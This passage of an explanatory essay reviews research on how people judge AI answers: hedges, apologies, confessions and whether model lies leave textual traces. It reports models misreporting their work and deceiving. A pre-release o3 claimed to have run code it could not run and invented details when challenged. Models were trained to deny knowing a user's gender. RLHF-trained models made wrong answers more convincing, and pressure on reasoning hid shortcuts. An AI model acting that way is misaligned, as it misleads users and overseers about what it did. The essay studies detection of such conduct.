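This falls to zero when p is about 0.74, so the same hedges would make readers of a more accurate system slightly worse off. The threshold is rough, because overall accuracy on hedged and unhedged answers did not differ significantly. Most of the gain came from wrong answers that had no hedge, where the first-person group also did better than the no-hedge group (43.6 versus 33.0 percent). Seeing occasional hedges may have made people warier of every answer, or the groups may have differed by chance.

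Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly, for instance because it found conflicting information. A few suspected it of trying to seem thoughtful or avoid liability. Both explanations were wrong, since the researchers had inserted the hedges at random, but readers could not have known that from the text.

### Plain statements sound confident

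Most answers contain no hedge. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 25 people questions about obscure capital cities. Participants saw only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on about 90 percent of replies that expressed certainty, about 90 percent of plain statements such as "The answer is", and about 10 percent of replies that expressed doubt. Readers therefore trust an answer that leaves out the model's doubts nearly as much as one that claims certainty.

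Hedges had a far larger effect here than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, probably because participants had nothing else to judge. When people also have a full answer, sources and a search engine, a hedge is one of many cues they can use.

Models usually answered in plain statements. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 on multiple-choice exam questions, and only about 5 percent of answers to plainly worded questions expressed certainty or doubt. When prompts asked the models to explain their reasoning or state how certain they were, 20 percent of answers expressed certainty and 14 percent expressed doubt. The wording was an informative but unreliable cue to accuracy, since 47 percent of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong, compared with 68 percent of those that expressed doubt.

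In a further test, participants played 50 rounds of the capitals game and learned after each one whether they had chosen correctly. When the model expressed certainty only about right answers and doubt only about wrong ones, people made the right choice 97 percent of the time. For another group, the model expressed certainty about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. In the remaining rounds, its wording again matched whether it was right, but people chose correctly only 86 percent of the time. A third group saw five right answers with needless hedges and recovered fully, reaching 98 percent. Misplaced certainty seems to impair people's choices for longer than needless hedging does, though each group had only about 25 people.

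Zhou and colleagues trace the shortage of hedges to the stage of training that uses people's preferences between answers. They examined a reward model, a program that guides training by predicting which answers people will prefer. Its average score was 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers that expressed certainty and −1.86 for hedged answers. The bias in people's own choices was much smaller. Hedges appeared in 5.0 percent of the texts they rejected and 4.5 percent of those they preferred. Even so, these findings more directly support Steyvers and colleagues' conjecture that training favors text that is too convincing.

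### Stronger wording and better-placed hedges

A confident statement does not always persuade people more than a neutral one. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. Detailed responses in a neutral tone changed beliefs the most. Confident responses also moved people's ratings, but were less likely to make them switch sides. After hedged responses, people were more likely to move away from the AI's position, sometimes because they had misread that position. A hedge can therefore turn readers against a claim instead of just making them unsure of it, which is a problem if the claim is true.

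A system's certainty also affects how sure people are of their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's confidence averaged 5.9 out of 7 when the AI system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Their confidence varied less with whether the advice was correct, averaging 5.8 for correct advice and 5.7 for incorrect advice.

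Confident wording can mislead people because systems sometimes express certainty when they are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They showed 210 people recordings in which a person told an AI system which puzzle piece to place. Most participants could not see the board and had to judge from the system's message whether it had picked the right piece. With the original messages, these participants accepted 78 percent of wrong moves and distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.50).

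The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message, and a hedge to moves they knew to be wrong. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36 percent, while people still accepted 74 percent of correct ones. Treating acceptance as a yes-or-no judgment of whether a move was correct gives an AUC of about 0.69. But a real system would have to place hedges without access to the correct answers. When Poelitz and colleagues placed the same hedges using the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors with an AUC of only about 0.55, the hedges did not help significantly.

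More detailed displays of uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing uncertainty alongside a model's answer. Marking it word by word made people agree with the model more, apparently without helping them catch errors. Marking it for each relationship the answer asserted made them click fewer links and run fewer searches, and they may have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

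### Whether models' hedges match their confidence

Hedges can help readers only if models use them when they are in doubt. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a small program on people's ratings to convert the wording of an answer into a confidence score. They then measured how well these scores separated right answers from wrong ones, counting a refusal to answer as zero confidence. The table gives the AUC for four models on a set of difficult factual questions:

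| Model | Wording, plain question | Wording, told to hedge when unsure | Confidence stated as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

GPT-5's ordinary wording did not indicate which of its answers were right, but the confidence numbers it gave on request did. Claude Sonnet 4's numbers were useless, but its hedges were informative when it was told to use them. Both models had information about their own reliability that a reader of their ordinary answers would mostly have missed. Newer models, whose wording may be more or less informative, have replaced all four.

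Another way to judge hedges is to ask whether they match the model's confidence, whatever the truth. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, estimated a model's confidence in a claim by having it answer the same question 20 more times and counting how often the new answers supported the claim. Another model rated how firmly the original answer stated it. Both scores run from 0 to 1, which gives:

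faithfulness = 1 − average |firmness − confidence|

The researchers gave equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that always sounded certain would score about 0.5. Its wording would be exactly right when it was fully confident and completely wrong when it had no confidence. Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 across ten sets of questions, and many used highly decisive language even when they were very uncertain. Simple instructions to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62, and prompts that encouraged a model to reflect on its own confidence helped further.

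These scores assume that a hedge signals the same level of confidence from a model as from a person. A model might instead use "perhaps" whenever it is 80 percent confident, which would mislead new readers but could still inform those who had learned how the model uses the word. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for consistent usage of this kind in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences containing it.

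The averages for different phrases were close together and changed with the kind of task. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader of these models' text could therefore learn something from the presence of a hedge, but little from its wording.

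People also disagree about what hedges mean. Tao and colleagues note that one reader might reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to express 30 percent confidence and another 70 percent. Some readers would therefore misunderstand even a model that used each phrase consistently.

### What a perfect hedge could tell the reader

Suppose a model had a different phrase for every level of confidence, always used the right one, and had readers who understood each phrase exactly. Someone relying only on the wording would then rank answers in the same order as the model's own confidence, and so get the same AUC. They could not do better, because the wording would contain no other information about whether an answer was right.

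*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews how well models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. On realistic factual questions, the AUC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, whether researchers measured confidence from word probabilities, repeated answers or other signals. The studies it cites include tests of older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so current models may do better.

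An AUC in this range is well above the 0.59 or so that Steyvers and colleagues found for readers, but avoiding most of the wrong answers would still mean rejecting many right ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25 percent of questions wrong and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71. Suppose it gives 100 answers and readers reject those with the least confident wording. To cut the wrong answers they accept from 25 to 5, they would also have to reject 52 percent of the right ones, leaving 36 of 75. With an AUC of 0.85, they would still have to reject about 28 percent of the right answers, and the loss would become negligible only at about 0.95.

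A model whose wording matches its confidence can still make mistakes confidently. If its training data repeated an error often enough, it may give the same wrong answer every time, and "I'm sure" would then honestly describe its state. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and argue that only better knowledge can remove them. They still think models should try to match their wording to their confidence, since a reader can treat a hedged error as a suggestion to check.

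The limit applies only when a reader judges by the wording alone. A reader who knows something about the subject can combine that knowledge with the hedge and judge the answer more accurately than with either alone, and one who looks up the hedged answers can find out which are right.

### When the model is trying to deceive

An honest model may state an error without hedging because it has no sign that the answer is wrong. A lying model has such a sign but also has a reason to hide it. It can also hedge for effect. In the game Werewolf, models playing wolves used more words of both certainty and doubt than those playing villagers.

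In a study by Asad and colleagues, models rated their own answers on *belief* (how likely the answer is to be correct) and *commitment* (how firmly the model could defend it). Instructions could change commitment with almost no effect on belief. In one set of ethical dilemmas, the researchers told Qwen3-32B to give false answers that seemed honest. Among the answers that counted as deceptive, commitment averaged 0.44 and belief 0.07. When they also told it to convey as much certainty as possible, commitment averaged 0.85 and belief 0.05.

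Student volunteers compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt without seeing the model's ratings. In 78 percent of comparisons, they said they would be more likely to follow the answer with higher commitment. In a separate test, answers with higher commitment sounded more confident to readers.

The result doesn't show that a confident tone caused the preference, because the commitment question told models to consider how coherent and persuasive an answer was. The answers with higher ratings may have been better argued. Both answers in each pair were deceptive, so the result also doesn't show whether readers would have preferred an honest one. But it suggests that a deceptive answer can have the qualities that attract readers even when a model rates it as almost certainly false.

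A model trying to make a false claim convincing can write "without question" whether it rates the claim's likelihood at 5 percent or 95, so a reader can't infer the model's belief from the phrase. Separately asking the model to rate how likely the claim is to be true, regardless of how persuasively the answer presents it, provides evidence that the answer lacks. If the model asserts a claim firmly and then rates it as probably false, the contradiction suggests dishonesty, as it does in the MASK benchmark.

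Asad and colleagues also tested situations that gave models a motive to deceive without instructing them to. When Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash rated these answers again in a new conversation, average belief ranged from 0.16 to 0.56 for deceptive answers and from 0.77 to 0.81 for the others.

Qwen's original belief ratings identified its deceptive answers with an AUC of 0.88 on one benchmark and 0.86 on another, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for its commitment ratings. For GLM, the belief ratings reached 0.72 and 0.83. Another model labeled the answers as deceptive or not after reading the reasoning behind them, so the AUCs measure agreement with its labels, which mostly matched those of human annotators.

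Someone using a chatbot could copy a suspicious answer into a new conversation and ask how likely it is to be true. A low rating alone does not prove that the answer was a lie, because an honest model may also doubt its answer. If the lie came from a company's hidden instructions, the new conversation might contain them too, and the model can also falsify its rating.

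## Apologies, admissions and a model's account of its own conduct

A reader who doubts an answer can also challenge the model in the same conversation. The reply may be an apology, an admission of a mistake or an explanation of how it happened. But the reply is more text from the same model, so the reader still has to judge whether it reliably indicates what the model did or will do next.

### What an apology conveys

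An apology between people usually acknowledges a wrong, expresses regret and commits the speaker to acting differently. The philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features of the weightiest apologies, including accepting responsibility, identifying the moral principle at stake and feeling appropriate emotions. A recorded message that apologizes to callers on hold has almost none of these features. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that a chatbot's apology is at best like the recording, even when it is longer and fits the situation better.

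Acknowledging the error is the part of an apology that a model can most plausibly provide. A reader can check a statement such as "The article I cited does not exist." But Magnus and colleagues point out that chatbots tend to apologize whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. If a model apologizes for right and wrong answers alike, its apology gives the user no further evidence that the answer was wrong. The apology would be informative if the model apologized only for wrong answers, or apologized more profusely for more serious mistakes, as better chatbots might do.

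Expressions of regret are less informative. Human writing is full of phrases like "I'm so sorry", and a model trained on it will produce them in suitable places whether or not it has any feelings, so they are not evidence of regret.

A model's promise to be more careful matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on its next answer. Resolving to be more careful can change what a person does, but a model's apology does not retrain the model. The apology stays in the text the model receives with the next question, so it may influence later answers in the same conversation. It usually has no effect on a new conversation unless the product stores information from earlier chats.

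Suppose a model invents a journal article, apologizes when the user cannot find it, promises to cite only real articles and then invents another. The apology correctly acknowledged that the first article did not exist. The promise turned out to be false, but that alone does not make it a lie. If the model consistently answers, when asked neutrally, that such promises do not stop it from inventing articles, the promise was a lie by the definition used here. If it answers that they do, the promise was an error, although the user would read the same words in both cases.

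A promise is more useful when it comes with a reason to expect improvement. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), one of the robot's messages after a failed delivery is just an apology and a promise that it won't happen again. Another is an explanation that a smudge on the robot's cameras caused the failure and that a staff member has cleaned the lens. Someone could check the explanation, and if it is true, the next delivery is more likely to succeed.

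### Apologizing for a lie

*Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023) tested apologies for a lie, whereas most experiments on machine apologies concern mistakes. It had 341 participants online and 20 in person, according to Nanowerk (2023). In a driving simulation, participants rushed a friend to the hospital. A robotic assistant told them that it had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under 20 miles per hour. On arrival, they learned that there had been no police, and the assistant gave one of five replies when asked about the false information.

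Three replies admitted the deception. One was a plain apology, one was emotional, and one explained that the assistant had feared the participant would drive recklessly. The fourth was "I am sorry", with no admission, and the fifth neither apologized nor admitted anything.

No reply fully restored trust, but the bare "I am sorry" restored the most. Among the replies that admitted the lie, the explanation restored the most trust. Rogers and colleagues suggest that people assume a machine's false information comes from a malfunction, and that the bare apology lets them keep assuming this.

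This fits research on trust between people, which distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity. According to *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, explaining the cause helps after a failure of competence, but a failure of integrity needs a different response. By admitting the lie, the driving assistant revealed that what had looked like a failure of competence was one of integrity. The most successful apology therefore worked partly because it left people with the wrong idea of what had happened.

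*Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* describes an experiment in which 368 people judged responses to an organization's ethical failure. They found an apology more credible than an excuse or a refusal to apologize, and that credibility helped repair trust. But the study calls apology a double-edged sword, because a response's effect on trust also depends on how much responsibility people assign to the organization.

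### Apologizing for a mistake

After an ordinary mistake, people generally trust a chatbot more if it responds in some way than if it says nothing. In *Can "AI" Repair Trust?*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) had 357 people use a simulated customer service chatbot that misunderstood a request or failed to understand it at all. Trust was higher when the chatbot apologized, explained the error or offered alternatives than when it made no attempt at repair, but asking the user questions did not help. Overall, trust after an apology did not differ significantly from trust after an explanation or an offer of alternatives.

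*Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026) also found that people building LEGO cars with guidance from a language model trusted it more when it pointed out its mistakes than when it did not. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025), an experiment with 512 participants, found that trust recovered more when an AI doctor took the blame for a failure than when it blamed something external. Emotional support also restored more trust than information did.

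The evidence on denial comes mainly from studies of robots. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which accepting blame worked better than denial, and denial sometimes worked less well than no response. For apologies, *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) counted three robot studies in which they repaired trust, three in which they did not and one in which they damaged it.

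In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, noticed a chatbot's mistake. Participants compared three replies, two at a time: a bare apology, an apology with an explanation and an apology with sympathy. They preferred explanations overall, but preferred sympathy when the chatbot had shown gender bias in its career advice. When it had invented a citation, no preference was statistically clear.

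The chatbot explained the invented citation by saying that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without verifying them in real time. It then offered a new citation. If the explanation is true, it is an equally good reason to doubt the new citation. The new one was sound only because Ashktorab and colleagues had designed every correction to succeed, and Alice accepted it with thanks whichever apology came before it.

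Correcting a mistake can also make a chatbot seem honest. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction later came from Drew itself, a webpage, or a second chatbot presented as an expert. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 after the expert chatbot's correction and 4.76 after the webpage's.

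Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction left Drew's credibility undamaged. Their figures show a difference between the groups, but participants rated Drew only at the end, so it is unclear whether trust fell in any group, or by how much.

The researchers had planned both Drew's false claim and its correction. One participant said that Drew's willingness to check and correct its own statements made it appear more honest, and another thought that Drew had believed the original claim. Because the exchange was scripted, Drew's apparent good faith was no evidence that the falsehood had been an honest mistake.

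### Restored trust and better answers

These apologies did not make the chatbots more reliable. A mistake is evidence about a system's accuracy, and an apology can lead people to disregard that evidence. Suppose someone expects a chatbot to be right 90 percent of the time and gives that expectation the weight of ten past observations. By the updating rule that Biswas and colleagues used, one mistake should lower the expected accuracy to 9 ÷ 11, or about 82 percent. If an apology brings it back to 90 percent, the person is ignoring the mistake, which would be reasonable only if the apology came with new information, for example that someone had fixed the cause.

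People seem to discount apologies after repeated failures. According to the research that *WSM-Aware HRI* reviews, apologies, explanations and promises all lose their power to restore trust as failures accumulate, and people lose more trust in a robot when it breaks a promise than when it fails after a simpler response. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment in which none of four strategies fully restored trust after repeated failures. By contrast, Sen and Lee cite research in which people ended up trusting a system more than they had at first, after it had visibly improved.

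People can discount an apology only if they notice the next failure. Users of a delivery robot can see that a package has not arrived, but chatbot users often get no feedback on whether an answer was right. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who received no feedback followed a consistently misleading advisor as readily as a helpful one.

### When a model explains what it did

A model's account of how it reached an answer can be as false as the answer itself. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research organization Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model could not run code in these conversations, but it often claimed that it had, and in one case it claimed to have done so on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users challenged such claims, it often invented more details to defend them.

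In one conversation, a user asked for a prime number, and the model claimed to have tested its answer with a program. When the user said the number was not prime, the model said it had made a copying error and no longer had the original. The user could show that the number was wrong but had no direct way to check this explanation. Such details might well make a person's story more believable, since people tend to take detail as a sign of honesty.

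The model's later explanations may have been errors rather than lies. Models like o3 write private reasoning before they answer, and Transluce noted that they no longer have access to it when the user sends another message. If a user then asks how the model found the number, it has to answer without a record of what it did. This cannot explain the original claim to have run a program, because the model still had its reasoning when it made that claim. Transluce was also looking for this behavior, partly with conversations that another model generated, so its examples do not show how often ordinary users would have encountered it.

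Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, found that people are poor at working out which parts of a model's reasoning text mattered. Some products show users this text, which might seem a better record than an explanation given afterward. The researchers took reasoning that two models had written for simple math problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the rewritten sentence had a different meaning, the original version had depended on the removed sentence.

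In one problem, a man runs 60-meter sprints, and a later step in the reasoning was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing an earlier sentence that gave the distance made no real difference to this step, presumably because the problem still stated the distance, though a reader would naturally assume that the step depended on that sentence. When the researchers instead removed "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", the model wrote something else.

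Eighty people each answered 50 questions about which of four sentences in a model's reasoning a later step depended on. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and the best participant scored 48 percent. On half of the questions, at least 50 percent of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40 percent of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42 percent). Accuracy was 38 percent for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21 percent, worse than guessing, for Qwen-3's.

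The test measured how single sentences affected later ones. It did not measure their effect on the final answer or whether the reasoning was honest. A sentence's content may also matter even if removing the sentence changes nothing, because other sentences repeat it. Still, the results suggest that a reader who treats the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer will often be wrong about which steps mattered.

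### Training models to confess

Other research suggests that models can report on their own conduct fairly accurately if developers train them to. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites evidence that models have access to information about themselves that outsiders lack and that their reports are causally linked to their internal states.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In each, the assistant gave a right or wrong answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the assistant replied honestly. According to *Split Personality Training*, models trained this way also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives, which the training examples did not mention.

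OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more elaborate method, tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a special instruction tells it to write a separate report, called a confession, that lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty, and admissions don't affect the score for the answer, so training gives the model no incentive to hide a failure.

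In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled each sentence with the required word count without making sure the count was right. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI reports that, averaged across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be about 9 percent if the model broke them in half of cases, and 44 percent if it broke them in a tenth.

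*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives a fuller breakdown for five tests of fabrication:

| | Model confessed | Model did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained a fabrication | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer contained no fabrication | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93 percent of its fabrications, but also confessed falsely after about 21 percent of answers that contained none. About 78 percent of its confessions were accurate. These rates are approximate because the four figures behind them add up to only 95.3 percent. Used as a yes-or-no signal, the confessions had an AUC of about 0.86.

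Confessions would be less accurate if fabrications were rarer. If only 5 percent of answers contained a fabrication and the model confessed at the same rates, about four in five confessions would be false. The absence of a confession would be more informative, because fewer than 1 percent of answers without one would contain a fabrication.

OpenAI found that almost all of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not recognized. Confessions should therefore be better at exposing lies than at exposing errors, because a model cannot admit to a mistake it has not recognized. When researchers trained the model with a weak judge that it could fool, the model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth is easier than inventing a coherent story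 that will pass inspection. It calls the work a proof of concept, with small-scale training.

A chatbot asked "Did you make that up?" may confess too readily, even if nobody trained it to make things up. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested whether models would admit to four traits they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to each trait in 7 or 8 of 40 questions, while two Qwen models did so at most once in 40. The researchers counted these as false confessions, but a model can invent citations without being trained to, so some of Llama's admissions to that trait may have been true.

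## Whether a model's lies leave marks in its text

A reader who has only a model's answer can fail to recognize a lie because the text contains no sign of it or because the reader misses the sign. In lens-model terms, a shortage of signs is the larger problem when people judge other people. One argument suggests that the shortage should be at least as severe with language models:

1. People's lies leak. Lying stirs emotion, takes mental effort and makes liars try to control how they come across, and each of these can affect what they say or write.
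2. A model's text need not show any of the three.
3. Developers train models to write text that people approve of, which weakens the cues people rely on.
4. A reader's impression of a model's sincerity should therefore be no better a guide to honesty than a person's demeanor, and possibly worse.

If a model's lies leave no signs in its text, teaching people to read more carefully would achieve little. If there are signs that people miss, training or software might help them.

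### Leaks from people and from models

Lying changes how people write, but only slightly. In *I Slept Like a Baby*, Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023) summarize research in which liars tended to use more negative emotion words, give fewer details and write less about themselves than truth tellers did. These differences could come from emotion, effort and self-control, though other explanations are possible.

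Their own data show that the traces can be faint. They took 400 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 400 that people had invented, and used software to estimate 13 traits of each writer from the wording, including age, empathy and five dimensions of personality. Only empathy differed significantly between the two groups. This is a limited test, because a lie would not obviously change how old a writer seems.

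People distinguish other people's lies from truths with an average accuracy of 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If a model's lies left no marks in its text, readers would therefore be only about four percentage points less accurate than they are with people.

The second premise is plausible. Someone inventing an alibi has to make up events, remember them and keep them consistent, perhaps while afraid of being caught. A language model does about the same amount of computation for each word whether the sentence is true or false, and its emotional language need not reflect any feeling. But models learned to write from human text, including stories in which liars hesitate and insist too strongly that they are telling the truth. A model might imitate these habits when it plays a liar, which might explain why the guilty suspect in Candussio and colleagues' game hedged more than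 the innocent one, and why models playing wolves in Werewolf chose slightly different words from those playing villagers.

*Did you lie?*, a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, gives an example of a lie with no such marks. The researchers trained a model to assume that the user was female but to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked directly, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing. It then replied that it had no information about the user's gender. A model that really had no such information could give the same reply, so a reader who saw only the reply would have to guess whether it was a lie.

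The model revealed the secret in another answer. When a user asked it to translate a sentence beginning "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine *allée* instead of the masculine *allé*. A French speaker who had not mentioned their gender might have noticed. The clue was the mismatch between the translation and the model's denial, not the way the denial was written.

The researchers built these models so that their visible answers would not reveal the lie. The example therefore shows that a model can lie without leaving marks in its text, but not how often this happens. A one-sentence denial also has less room for a telltale sign than a long false story does.

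### Training on approval

The third premise concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the stage of training in which a reward model steers the language model toward answers people are likely to prefer. Steyvers and colleagues conjectured that RLHF favors text that is too convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers from the same models before and after such training. In a reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could consult the passage and saw the model's choice and its argument. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments.

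| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Mistaken judgments overall, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The training barely increased the share of answers that were right, yet people approved more answers. They also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than simply becoming more trusting. In the second reading setup, approvals rose by 9.4 percentage points and mistaken judgments by 7.4. If the share of right answers stayed the same, about 8.4 points of the extra approval went to wrong answers and only 1.0 to right ones.

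Wen and colleagues also examined how training changed the answers. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One person accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed the tests people wrote for them.

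Many of these wrong answers may have been errors rather than lies. Wen and colleagues tested the models trained with RLHF using a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and it did little better than guessing. A similar detector had been almost perfect (an AUC of 0.993) on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs. One possible reason for the difference is that the RLHF-trained models did not represent their answers as wrong.

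A later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far the findings apply to ordinary training. They found that the training software had cut the reading passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument that sounded right without being able to check it.

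Chandna and colleagues then repeated the second reading setup with the full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, but had stayed near 50 percent in the original experiment. When they reintroduced the problems with missing information but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though it no longer earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate. The original result seems to depend on several details of the setup.

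Wen and colleagues defend the limited information as realistic, because human evaluators often cannot check everything either. Chandna and colleagues reply that a developer would normally treat such severe cuts as bugs. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial products trained on users' feedback. They repeated only one of the three setups. They also did not ask people to judge the new answers, so they did not test whether a model that is right 72 percent of the time still makes its remaining mistakes sound convincing.

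Training could have that effect even if it never encouraged persuasion. Suppose a model gives 30 wrong answers in every 100, and raters recognize 20 of them. If training eliminates 18 of the 20 they recognize but only 2 of the 10 they miss, 10 wrong answers remain, and raters recognize 2. The model gives a third as many wrong answers, but the share that raters recognize falls from 67 to 20 percent.

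Penalizing a visible sign of bad conduct can also remove the sign without stopping the conduct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's private reasoning. The pressure cut the model's mentions of shortcuts by 61 percent, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

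The third premise therefore seems right when the people or programs giving rewards cannot check the facts, and doubtful when they can. It also supports "no better than demeanor" more than "possibly worse", because making false answers resemble true ones moves a reader's AUC toward 0.5. The AUC falls below 0.5 only when the cues mislead readers, as they did when readers found GPT-4 Turbo's rewritten fabrications more truthful than real stories.

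### Differences that machines can measure

One objection is that machine-written text differs measurably from human writing. Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson compared hotel reviews by ChatGPT with honest and invented reviews by people. According to Giorgi and colleagues' account of the study, ChatGPT's reviews expressed more positive emotion, used more adjectives, and were more analytic in style and harder to read.

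Giorgi and colleagues added 400 reviews by ChatGPT-3.5 to their 800 human-written ones. The estimated traits varied less among ChatGPT's reviews than among people's. Using only those traits, a simple statistical program separated types of review with an AUC of up to 0.966.

The researchers call ChatGPT's reviews inherently deceptive, because a chatbot cannot stay in a hotel. But this means that all the honest reviews in the comparison were written by people. A program could do well by recognizing ChatGPT's style without detecting anything about honesty. That would not help chatbot users, who already know that a machine wrote the answer and need to know how a model's lies differ from its honest statements.

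Two experiments with games made that kind of comparison, or something close to it. Programs did better than guessing at identifying the guilty suspect in Candussio and colleagues' game and the wolves in Cui and colleagues' game. Both experiments used only text, so the argument goes too far if it implies that deceptive model text never contains a usable signal. But the signal may have come from the model's role in the game rather than from its lies.

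In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of lying in a model's answers to a fixed set of unrelated questions, asked after a suspected lie. One question was in a made-up language. Models that had just lied tended to answer differently, and a simple program learned to detect this, even in models it had not been trained on. *Did you lie?* reports an AUC of 0.76 for the program on lies told to reach a goal. A person would struggle to do the same by eye, because the program used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" across the whole set of questions.

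*Did you lie?* compared this method with a language model that judged the private reasoning and with two methods that examined internal activity. To test lies that a prompt had called for, it used trivia questions that the models answered correctly when asked neutrally. Across 31 models of very different sizes, all four methods tended to work better on more capable models. This is some evidence that prompted lies do not become harder to detect as models improve, at least for methods that can use more than the visible answer.

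The results were much worse for 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide something, such as the model that denied knowing the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, so guessing gives 0.5. The three methods that did not read the private reasoning had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when the original versions of these models were prompted to lie, but they scored only 0.65, 0.52 and 0.50 on the lies of the trained versions.

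Only the judge that read the private reasoning still did well, at 0.82. That figure is probably inflated, because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning openly stated what they were hiding. It is also weak evidence of how well someone could detect lies from the final answer alone.

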